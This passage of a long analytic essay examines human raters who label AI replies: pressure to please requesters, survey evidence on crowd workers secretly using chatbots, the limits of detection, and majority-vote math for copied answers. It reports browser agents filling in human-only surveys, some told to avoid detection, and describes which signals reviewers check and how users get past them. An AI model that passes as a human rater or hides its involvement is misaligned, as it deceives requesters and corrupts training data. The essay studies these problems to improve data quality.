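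Other economists disagree about how unavoidable the trade-off is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm can get both effort and truthful reports from a carefully designed contract, called an integrity contract. Platforms that only accept or reject each answer offer nothing close to such a contract. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that competition between employees can lead them to agree too much with preconceived ideas. Their model concerns investment decisions, but a platform that gives the best-ranked raters the most work would create a similar contest.

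### Experiments on pleasing the researcher

Orne (1962), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, argued that participants try to be "good subjects" by working out what a study is meant to show and helping to show it. They use cues such as rumours, the setting and the procedure itself, which he called the demand characteristics of the experiment. Researchers now call the resulting distortion a demand effect.

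Orne had noticed how readily people obey an experimenter. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically asked why, while others he asked to do them as part of an experiment typically asked where. In another trial he gave people 2,000 sheets of additions, and they generally continued for several hours, even when a card told them to tear up each finished sheet and start the next. Orne called these trials highly informal, with three or four people in each group. They show that people will do tedious work for an experimenter, which is different from giving false answers.

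He also suspected that subtle cues influence people more than obvious ones. A person who sees what the researcher expects may lean the other way to be fair. If that applies to raters, a requester who openly states a preference could bias them less than one who hints at it, provided the raters believe they are free to disagree.

Large online experiments have since found that telling participants what the researchers expect has small effects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) ran seven experiments with about 19,000 participants on eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money or working for pay. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to do more than normal, and others that they expected less. The gap between these groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant in most tasks. When the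 researchers instead told people "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. In the effort task, they estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to participants as a 20% rise in pay.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. Telling a random share of respondents what the researchers hoped to find did not strengthen the hoped-for result. They then offered some respondents 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, one experiment tested how describing a country as a democracy affects support for using military force against it, and the bonus increased that effect by 14 percentage points. In a welfare experiment, the bonus added 5 points, which was borderline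 significant. The bonus had no detectable effect on respondents supplied by the survey company Qualtrics.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told participants the hypothesis in three experiments with 2,254 people. This changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers expected but not their behaviour. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the possible impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

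### Whether the results carry over to paid raters

These studies are good evidence that most people don't distort their answers merely because they know what the requester hopes to find, but they are weaker evidence about people whose income depends on the requester's approval.

Some of the survey respondents may not have noticed the hint. Even after Mummolo and Peterson stated a hypothesis, many respondents could not pick it from a list a few minutes later. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays a researcher's objection that the small effects may reflect only this inattention. The Qualtrics respondents, whose answers the bonus didn't change, seemed less attentive than those on Mechanical Turk. A rater who has to follow a guide to keep the job has much more reason to read it.

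Mechanical Turk workers depend on approval, since a low approval rate shuts them out of later work. Mummolo and Peterson chose the site partly because they expected demand effects to be strongest there, yet the workers did not adjust their answers to support the hypothesis until the researchers offered them money to do so. This is the best reason to doubt that raters slant their answers just to be agreeable. But researchers rarely reject a survey because of the opinions in it, and the workers may have known that. A rater whose requester scores them on agreement is more like the workers who were offered money.

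Raters also have much more at stake than 25 cents. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 86% of workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of workers were paid for such time. Raters also have longer to learn what the requester wants. Each respondent in the survey experiments saw only one version and had to imagine the others, whereas a rater may see hundreds of similar comparisons and find out which answers the requester rejects.

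The studies also measured different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis widened the difference between two groups, which would not change if a hint pushed both groups' answers up by the same amount. In a rating task, that shared shift is the problem, because the requester uses the answers themselves. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured shifts in the answers, so their results are more useful here.

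If raters shifted by similar amounts, weak hints would do little harm to the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time, the requester seems to want the wrong answer, and half of the measured gap applies in that direction. At the average for weak hints, each rater's accuracy falls to about 67%, and a panel of five is right 80% of the time instead of 84%. At the average for explicit requests, each rater's accuracy falls to about 56%, and the panel is right 61% of the time. A panel of 101 would still be right about 89% of the time. At the top of the range, each rater's accuracy falls to 46%, and a larger panel is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. These figures are based on effects measured in tasks quite unlike rating, so they give only a rough idea of how strong the pressure must be before it matters.

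A requester could measure the pressure directly with the same method. They could tell some raters, "We expect most people to prefer the shorter reply," tell others the same about the longer reply, and compare the two groups' answers on the same pairs. A wide gap would mean the raters' ordinary answers may also depend on what they think the requester wants. The requester should discard the answers from this test, and telling the raters about it beforehand would spoil it.

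### Applying a standard and judging it

A good reply to much of this is that following the requester's guide is the job. If a company wants short replies without emojis, a contractor who enjoys emojis can still honestly mark down a long reply full of them, because the company asked whether the reply meets its standard.

A jury theorem can apply to that answer. If a guide tells raters to flag replies that give a drug dose without a warning, a majority of them may well apply the rule more reliably than one rater would. But the raters have given no opinion on whether the rule is good, so on that question the requester has only the views of the people who wrote the guide, however many raters there are.

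The difference limits how often the majority can pick the better reply. Suppose the guide favours the better reply in 80% of pairs, and raters are no more likely to misapply the guide when it is wrong than when it is right. One rater who applies it correctly 70% of the time picks the better reply 62% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five does so 70% of the time. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 80% but never exceeds it. A developer who says that thousands of people preferred the model's replies is therefore claiming too much if those people were applying the developer's own guide. Coyne's extension model describes such ratings more accurately.

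In practice the two kinds of judgment are often mixed. OpenAI first asked the InstructGPT contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that this required too much speculation about how people would use the output. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These are easier to answer consistently, but by choosing them OpenAI had already decided much of what would count as harm. The contractors still relied on their "best judgment" as well as the instructions.

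Where a guide has gaps or contradictions, as Project Lily's reportedly does, a rater must either give their own view or guess what the staff would say. A contractor who fears losing work will probably guess. The requester could reduce this by asking both whether the reply meets the guide and which reply the rater would choose without it. Bonuses and rejections should depend only on the first answer. Raters would then face no penalty for disagreeing on the second, but they would have to believe this, and those whose employers have suspended them without pay may not.

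## How often raters use chatbots, and what has been tried to stop it

A rater who has to work fast, or to guess what the requester will accept, can now ask a chatbot for an answer. It responds in seconds and usually passes attention checks. Researchers have measured how often people use chatbots when they write summaries or fill in surveys for pay. Those figures are a poor guide to how often raters use them to choose the better of two replies, which is a different kind of work.

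### Paid summaries in 2023

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise a medical research abstract in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Horta Ribeiro had used the same task in a study published in 2019, so the team already had summaries that people had certainly written themselves. They trained a small language model to distinguish those from 320 summaries that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. It classified 99% of unseen examples correctly. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

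Forty-four workers submitted 46 new summaries. The classifier estimated a probability above 50% that ChatGPT had written the text for 21 summaries (46%), and above 98% for 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33–46% reflects only the choice of threshold. When the small sample is also taken into account, the confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

The team also logged keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier, at its stricter setting, labelled all five as human. Pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted passages from the abstract. But of the 13 summaries that involved pasting and shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, the classifier labelled ten as ChatGPT's. The keystroke logs and the classifier's labels agree well enough to show that many of these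 workers used a chatbot.

### Asking people to stop, and making it harder

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that caters mainly to academic researchers. Three ways of counting gave estimates of chatbot use between 33% and 35%. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 new workers to nine groups, combining three kinds of request with three ways of showing the abstract, two of which made it harder to copy. Some workers were told nothing about chatbots, some were asked to summarise the abstract in their own words, and some were told not to use ChatGPT or other AI and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

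The table gives the classifier's estimate of chatbot use in each group and, in brackets, the share of workers who later admitted to it.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% (15.8%) | 21.5% (10.4%) | 24.1% (4.9%) |
| Use your own words | 28.5% (13.2%) | 19.8% (6.6%) | 19.3% (3.6%) |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% (3.0%) | 15.9% (6.6%) | 15.8% (9.1%) |

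An explicit ban combined with either obstacle cut the classifier's estimate of chatbot use from 27.6% to about 16%. Asking people to use their own words made almost no difference. The ban alone lowered the estimate by less than 4 percentage points, but lowered the share who admitted using a chatbot by nearly 13 points. With about 80 people in each group, a single comparison is uncertain, but it suggests that a ban reduces admitted chatbot use more than actual use.

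The experiment gave another reason to doubt self-reports. The researchers had strong evidence of chatbot use by 31 workers, who had either finished impossibly fast or pasted in text from ChatGPT's own interface. Only 11 of them admitted it.

In the study's published version, also called *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, summaries that the classifier attributed to a chatbot kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, and were much more alike. Workers who read the explicit ban kept fewer keywords. A requester who only wants good summaries may therefore get worse ones by banning chatbots. But a requester who wants to know how different people understand a text loses that information when many of them submit much the same summary.

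### Surveys in 2025

More recently, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. All had approval rates above 98% on their platform. The survey had both written-answer and multiple-choice questions and paid $15 an hour. The web page recorded copying, pasting, typing, switching between browser tabs, and the time each person took.

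Xu and Malkin flagged participants if they copied text from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, if they pasted something for every written question, or if they said at the end that they had used AI. One participant pasted a passage that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from ChatGPT's website, and deleted those words before submitting.

| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Flagged |
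|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, with pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5%, judged from other signs |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the Mechanical Turk participants may not all have been independent people. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of them may have been working together, or one person may have run several accounts. The 83.7% figure is therefore better evidence about the state of Mechanical Turk than about what an ordinary person does when a chatbot is available.

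The request asked participants to agree to complete the survey without AI and explained that the researchers wanted real people's opinions. The number flagged fell from four to none, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Xu and Malkin still recommend the request, which costs nothing.

Blocking copy and paste had worse results. Xu and Malkin had to go through each person's answers and logs by hand because their main signs of chatbot use depended on pasting. They estimated that at least 27.5% may have used a chatbot, a figure that can't be compared directly with 83.7%. They also found that 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to one about combining personal data. For 14% there was no keystroke record, which suggests that they had switched off the code that blocked pasting.

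Flagged participants wrote longer answers, and their answers were more alike. Asked how drone operators should handle their data, they wrote a median of 31 words and raised four themes, while the others wrote a median of 12 words and raised one. A standard measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.535 among flagged answers and 0.347 among the rest. When the survey asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

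Flagged participants also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the others. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone capturing their image in a bedroom. These differences may not reflect a chatbot's opinions, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants worked on Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others worked on Prolific, which makes this mostly a comparison between two platforms. Random clicking could also produce the differences. Only 67% of flagged participants passed a simple reading question, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots tested got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

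Nobody knows which participants used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin had hoped to build a detector from a pilot in which they randomly assigned 88 students to use a chatbot or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers. Two researchers who read the survey answers without relying on the logs cleared 11 participants whom the rules had flagged and suspected six whom the rules had not flagged. The rules would wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor and pastes them in, and would miss someone who photographs the screen with a phone and retypes a chatbot's answer.

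### Detectors, researchers' experience and workers' own reports

Another way to estimate chatbot use is to compare surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four language models to judge whether people had written the answers to seven surveys. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, so any answers flagged there as AI-written were almost certainly false alarms. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged an average of 6% of answers in the 2021 surveys and 31% in the three from 2023 and 2024. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse, flagging over 40% of the 2021 answers.

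The false alarms allow a rough correction. If a detector flags a share f of human answers and catches every answer from a chatbot, the share s that chatbots wrote satisfies

$$\text{flagged} = s + (1-s)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\text{flagged}-f}{1-f}$$

With this correction, the four detectors give estimates of 20%, 25%, 26% and 32%, which are much closer together than the raw figures. The true share would be higher if the detectors missed some chatbot answers. For example, if GPT-3.5-Turbo caught only 70% of them, its estimate would rise from 26% to 38%. These figures are rough, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's false alarm rate varied from 1% to 14% across the four earlier surveys, which covered different subjects from the later ones.

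Zhang and colleagues also generated 20 likely chatbot answers to each question and looked for submissions that closely resembled one of them. At a strict setting, this flagged 0.2% of answers from 2021 and 2.1% of the later ones. The method also found a participant who had submitted a chatbot message that offered to help and asked what the question was. This approach makes few false accusations but probably misses most people who use chatbots, since a chatbot can word an answer in many ways.

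Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed chatbot text among them. Because this figure counts researchers who noticed chatbot text, it doesn't show what share of workers use chatbots. The most experienced researchers reported it more often, perhaps because they had run more studies or had learned what to look for.

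Most of those 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning, attention checks or both, but still found chatbot text. Of the 44, 57% excluded the answers, 39% rejected the workers' submissions, and 14% kept the answers without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which Velutharambath and colleagues had not asked them to avoid.

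In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024) twice surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Prolific about their own use of generative AI. Reported use did not change between the surveys, but workers on Mechanical Turk reported using it much more often than workers on the other two platforms. This fits the gap that Xu and Malkin found.

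Whether people admit to using AI seems to depend on who asks and how. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for written questions. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using them, including the five flagged from the logs, although they were told that their answer would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin's figures imply that 39 of the 49 participants in the ordinary survey pasted text suspiciously and that 17 of these admitted using AI.

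Estimates of chatbot use on Prolific fell from about a third in 2023 to 8% in 2025, while those for Mechanical Turk rose from 33–46% to 84%. These figures don't establish a trend, because the tasks and detection methods differed. People may have been more tempted to use a chatbot for summarising a medical abstract, which is tedious and which chatbots do well, than for a short survey about drones. The difference between platforms is the most consistent result, since it appears in both the logs and workers' own reports.

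### Contractors who train chatbots

Some people who train AI for a living use chatbots to do it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One person said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that using it was the quickest way to lose the work.

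Some contractors review others' work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast submission. One document tells these reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other detector, because detectors are unreliable. It also bars them from using AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. It tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell the suspected person what raised the suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

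Because of this secrecy, an honest contractor who writes fluently and repeats certain phrases could lose the work without learning why. In workplace chat channels, reviewers and others post texts and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer was usually yes, but people mostly post texts that already look suspicious, and the people answering don't know either.

Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, an AI-training company that hires people to review ChatGPT material. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had only needed "a little boost" and had taken no joy in the job.

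New Scientist published interviews with other AI trainers in June 2026, which HuffPost Greece summarised. A worker it calls Alice said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI and visibly tried to enforce them, but she didn't think they could stop it. She thought only careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the habits that reviewers look for. She blamed short contracts and low pay. Planet Earth and Beyond's *"AI Inbreeding" Is Making An Already Bad Problem Even Worse* quotes her as saying that "if these companies want quality data, then they should offer quality contracts."

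Another worker, Bob, had used AI against the rules before his employer promoted him to a job catching others who did. Monitoring software took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab or folders whose names revealed AI use. Bob said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. A third worker, Carol, first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to run everything through the chatbot. She now uses one model to draft scenarios for training and another to produce the accompanying files.

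These accounts show that some AI trainers use chatbots despite a ban, and that several companies treat this as a serious problem, but they don't show how common the practice is. People with something to tell are more likely to talk to journalists, and we can't infer much from the number of contractors removed without knowing how many escape notice. If a project removed 100 of its 10,000 contractors, it could be that 1% used AI and the reviewers caught them all, or that 20% did and the reviewers caught one in twenty.

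Much of the work in these reports also involves writing. Carol writes scenarios, and Project Lily's reviewers write critiques of ChatGPT's replies. Mark Lee, of the University of Birmingham, told New Scientist that models can deteriorate badly if they train on text from other models, but he called this the worst case and thought that even 10% human data might prevent it. His concern is about text, but a rater can also pass on a chatbot's choice between two replies without adding any chatbot text to the training data. The reward model then learns the chatbot's preferences as if they were a person's.

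### Choosing between two replies

None of these studies measured how often raters use a chatbot to decide which of two replies is better. The figures for written work could be too high or too low for comparisons, where raters have a different amount to gain from using a chatbot and a different chance of getting caught.

Writing 100 words takes several minutes, so a chatbot saves a lot of effort, but clicking on reply A or B takes only a second. In the earlier example of a comparison that pays 20 cents, careful reading earned $12 an hour and a quick glance $48. Copying the question and both replies into a chatbot and reading its verdict might take 20 seconds, which would earn $36. If nobody checks the answers, guessing pays better than copying. Xu and Malkin's participants pasted in their written answers but failed an easy multiple-choice question, which they may have answered by guessing.

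Quality checks can give raters a reason to copy a chatbot's answers. In the earlier example, a requester who dropped everyone with fewer than 13 correct answers to 20 gold questions lost 23% of careful raters, who were each right 70% of the time. If a chatbot answers 85% of the same questions correctly, a rater who copies it fails only 0.6% of the time. The check removes most guessers, but it also removes careful raters more often than those who copy. Time limits probably have a similar effect, since a chatbot can read a long document much faster than a person can. Asking for a written reason with each choice also makes a chatbot more useful.

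Copying a chatbot's choice leaves much less evidence than copying its text, because there are no stock phrases to notice and nothing to paste. Xu and Malkin flagged only people who pasted or admitted using a chatbot. If their survey had contained only multiple-choice questions and people had used chatbots to the same extent, they would have flagged only those who admitted it, 19 of the 49 people on Mechanical Turk instead of 41, and none on Prolific instead of five.

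Reviewers can examine a written critique, but they may learn little from it about how the rater made the choice. A contractor on a project like Project Lily could ask a chatbot which reply is better and then explain its verdict in their own words. That contractor would be passing on the chatbot's judgment, yet would be much less likely to get caught than one who reaches a verdict alone and asks a chatbot to tidy up the explanation.

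A requester could also look for raters who agree with a chatbot unusually often. This works best on comparisons where honest raters often disagree with the chatbot, because in most easy comparisons they and a good chatbot will choose the same reply anyway.

Choices can hide other kinds of dishonesty too. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random, and sometimes picked the worst reply on purpose to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but it would in a small panel. If five careful raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right with probability 0.837. If one of them answers at random, this falls to 0.784, the same as for three careful raters. If one deliberately picks the reply they think is worse,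 and judges as well as the others, it falls to 0.731. Gold questions would expose this saboteur fairly quickly, but not someone who copies a good chatbot.

### Why every method misses some users

Detectors that analyse text make too many mistakes to justify taking away someone's work. Suppose contractors submit 1,000 critiques, a chatbot wrote 80 of them, and a detector catches 90% of those. If the detector also flags about 6% of human writing, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did in the surveys from 2021, it flags 72 chatbot critiques and about 57 human ones, so about 44% of its flags are wrong. With GPT-4's false alarm rate, 84% would be wrong. This supports the ban on detectors in the OpenAI project documents, though human reviewers also make errors, and nobody has published the error rate of the reviewers on those projects.

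Detectors trained for a single task do much better. The classifier for medical summaries was right 99% of the time because it was trained on many human and ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. Few requesters have human answers to their own tasks from before late 2022. The classifier was also trained on ChatGPT's output from 2023, so a worker who uses a different chatbot, or asks the chatbot to write plainly, may go undetected.

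Logs of activity on the rating page can't show chatbot use on a phone, and some of what they record is poor evidence. For example, honest raters also have to switch browser tabs when they look up facts. Xu and Malkin found that counting everyone who often switched tabs as a chatbot user matched their main rules for identifying chatbot use for 79.9% of participants. Counting nobody as a chatbot user would have matched for 76.9%. Their figures imply that tab switching picked out 24 of the 46 participants flagged by the main rules, along with 18 whom those rules had cleared.

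Speed is no more reliable as a sign of chatbot use. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, workers who admitted using a chatbot finished 22% faster than the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged participants took longer, a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 64% told Velutharambath and colleagues that very fast work was one of the signs, and OpenAI's reviewers also look for it. Fast work is often worth checking whatever the cause, but a rater who lets a chatbot answer while doing something else can easily take as long as a careful one.

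The 2023 experiment showed that bans reduce chatbot use without ending it, and they may make people less willing to admit it. Blocking copy and paste discourages chatbot use but also removes one of the best clues to it. According to the published version of that study, strict measures can backfire for this reason when a requester needs to know who used a chatbot.

Closer surveillance would catch more people. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort and propose that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. Such browsers would stop a rater from opening a chatbot on the same computer but not on a second device. All-day screen recording is also a lot to ask of contractors who work from home.

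### Agents that fill in the form

A newer problem is the browser agent, a program that uses a language model to read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. Xu and Malkin believe nobody in their survey used one, because the main products came out after it. In February 2026 they tested agents from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Perplexity on three versions of the survey: the ordinary one, one that asked people not to use AI, and one that blocked pasting. Each agent attempted each version ten times under each of three kinds of instruction, for 270 attempts.

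Gemini refused to complete the survey every time. Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, and Perplexity in 21 of 30. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed 7 of 30. Claude and Perplexity were both less likely to complete the survey when instructed to do so "without being detected".

Perplexity entered its answers by pasting, so the version that blocked pasting stopped it completely. Claude completed 18 of 30 attempts on that version, and its typing produced neither paste events nor ordinary keyboard events. A requester could notice the missing keystrokes, but not on a page where raters only click on a reply, because no keystrokes are expected there.

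When asked whether AI had helped, the agents said so in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. People disclose AI use much less often, so this simple question may currently catch a larger share of agents than of people who copy from chatbots. That depends on the companies that make the agents continuing to train them to disclose. Xu and Malkin point out that agents are changing quickly, and that users could give them more detailed instructions, such as to lie about using AI. The survey's consent form also made clear that the researchers wanted human answers, which Gemini gave as its reason for refusing, so an agent has less reason to stop on a rating page that doesn't mention this.

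### When help from a chatbot does no harm

Xu and Malkin counted any help with a written answer as chatbot use, because they could not tell an answer that a chatbot invented from one that it only corrected. The difference matters to the requester, because a contractor who decides in Spanish that a reply is rude and uses a chatbot to translate the explanation into English has still given their own judgment. The same is usually true of someone who uses a chatbot to fix their grammar. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns against treating all use of language models as cheating and asks whether text run through a spellchecker counts as human.

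Checking a fact with a chatbot is often harmless too. If a reply claims that a bridge opened in 1932, a rater who asks a chatbot, follows its link to a reliable source and reads the date there is doing the job well. If the rater simply accepts the chatbot's answer, the rating is only as reliable as the chatbot, and many raters who do this will make the same mistakes. The check is also not independent if the same model wrote the reply, because the model may repeat its own error.

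Whether chatbot use is harmless depends on what the requester wants to learn. Velutharambath and colleagues regard it as less of a concern in tasks that involve facts or finding information, or where people and AI are meant to work together, and as a serious problem where a study needs genuine human judgments. A requester who wants to know whether code runs might not care whether the rater or a chatbot found the bug. But if the requester wants to know which of two jokes people find funnier, paying a rater who asks a chatbot costs more than asking the chatbot directly and provides nothing useful.

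A requester could allow translation, grammar correction and fact-checking, ban asking a chatbot which reply is better, and ask raters to report with each answer what help they used. This would be easier to follow than a total ban, and raters who need a translation would not be breaking the rules. It would still rely on raters to be honest about the banned use, which no log reliably records. Carol's account also suggests that limited use can grow. She began by having a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, which many requesters would consider harmless, and ended up giving it all of her work.

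## What copied answers do to a majority verdict

Nobody has measured how often raters let a chatbot choose between two replies, but we can calculate how any given amount of copying affects a majority vote. The same calculation applies to raters who all assume that the requester likes cautious replies, or who all pick the longer reply to save time, because their answers also come from one source.

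### One model for every shared source

Suppose each rater copies the source with probability c. Otherwise the rater judges alone and is right with probability p, whether or not the source is right. The source gives every copier the same answer to a question, and that answer is right with probability m.

On questions where the source is right, each vote is right with probability c + (1−c)p. Where it is wrong, only a rater who judges alone can be right, so the probability falls to (1−c)p. Let M_n(a) stand for Condorcet's formula, the probability that a majority of n independent raters is right when each is right with probability a. The majority's accuracy is then

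$$P_n = m\,M_n\big(c+(1-c)p\big) + (1-m)\,M_n\big((1-c)p\big)$$

If five raters each copy the same chatbot half the time and otherwise judge independently with p = 0.7, each vote is right with probability 0.85 when the chatbot is right, and the majority is right with probability 0.973. When the chatbot is wrong, each vote is right with probability 0.35 and the majority with probability 0.235. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.7 × 0.973 + 0.3 × 0.235, or 0.752, compared with 0.837 for five independent raters. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but copying has cut the panel's advantage over a single rater by more than half.

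If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the same panel reaches an accuracy of 0.900, so copying helps. But the requester could have got that accuracy by asking the chatbot once. Copying also raises each rater's accuracy to 0.8, and five independent raters that good would reach 0.942. When half the answers are copies, the chatbot has to be right at least 82% of the time for a panel of five to gain from copying. A panel of eleven gains only if the chatbot is right about 91% of the time, because eleven independent raters are already more accurate than five.

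| Answers copied | Source right | One rater | Five raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.70 | 0.837 | above 0.999 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.818 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.752 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.877 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.90 |

A very large panel almost always reaches the right verdict if each vote is more likely right than wrong. When the source is wrong, that requires (1−c)p to exceed one half, which means

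$$c < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

With p = 0.7 the limit is about 0.29, the same as for hurried raters who share a shortcut. If a smaller share of raters copy, the independent judges outvote the copied errors, and a large enough panel is almost certain to be right however bad the source is. If a larger share copy, a large panel is only as accurate as the source. Copying from a good chatbot can make a small panel more accurate, but it can also keep a large panel from being more accurate than the chatbot.

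The limit falls to 0.17 for raters who are right 60% of the time and rises to 0.44 for those who are right 90% of the time. Less competent raters therefore have a lower limit, although they have more reason to copy. If raters copied choices as often as Xu and Malkin suspected survey participants of using a chatbot, the copying rate would be well below the limit on Prolific (under 10%) and far above it on Mechanical Turk (over 80%).

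### Correlated votes and common causes

Correlation measures how strongly two raters tend to be right or wrong together. It is zero if they are independent and one if they are always right or wrong together. When the source is exactly as accurate as the raters, the correlation between any two of them is c². Raters who copy half the time have a correlation of 0.25, and the limit of 0.29 on copying corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08.

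Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the jury theorem's conclusion about large groups still holds when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is small enough. How small it must be depends on what causes the correlation. The raters described earlier who are right 80% of the time on five questions in six, and 20% of the time on the sixth, a trap question, have a correlation of about 0.24, almost the same as the copying raters. Yet the majority verdict of a very large panel is right with probability 0.833 for these raters and 0.70 for the copying raters.

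Kaniovski (2008) calculates the highest and lowest reliability a jury can have, given its members' competence and the dependence between them. He also finds that adding members to a positively correlated jury can hurt up to a certain size and help beyond it. When half the answers are copied from a source that is right 70% of the time, adding raters instead helps up to a panel of five, after which accuracy falls slowly towards 0.70.

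Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argued in 2013 that jury theorems should take account of common causes, meaning anything that affects several people's opinions at once, such as shared evidence or a misleading photograph. Their repaired theorem, the cautious one in the trap example, requires votes to be independent only once we have fixed both the common causes and the true answer. Copying raters meet this condition, since nothing links their votes once we know what the chatbot answered.

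The repaired theorem also drops the assumption that competence always exceeds one half. It requires instead that, for any margin, questions on which raters' competence is that far above one half are at least as common as questions on which it is that far below. Under this condition, adding raters never makes the majority less reliable. The trap example meets the condition, because competence is 0.3 above one half on most questions and 0.3 below on the rest. The copying raters fail it, because their competence is 0.15 below one half whenever the chatbot is wrong and never 0.15 above. This is why adding raters can make their verdict worse.

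### Agreement as a warning

Copying makes ratings look better than they are. In the example with a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, two raters agree on 68.5% of questions, compared with 58% if they worked independently. A requester who uses agreement to measure quality would conclude that the raters had improved.

Copying makes unanimous verdicts especially misleading. Five independent raters all agree 17% of the time, and only 1.4% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. When half the answers are copies, all five agree 35% of the time, and 10% of those verdicts are wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes the same problem for someone who asks several AI systems one question. Unanimity looks the same whether all the answers are right or all are wrong, and shared errors make the second case more common.

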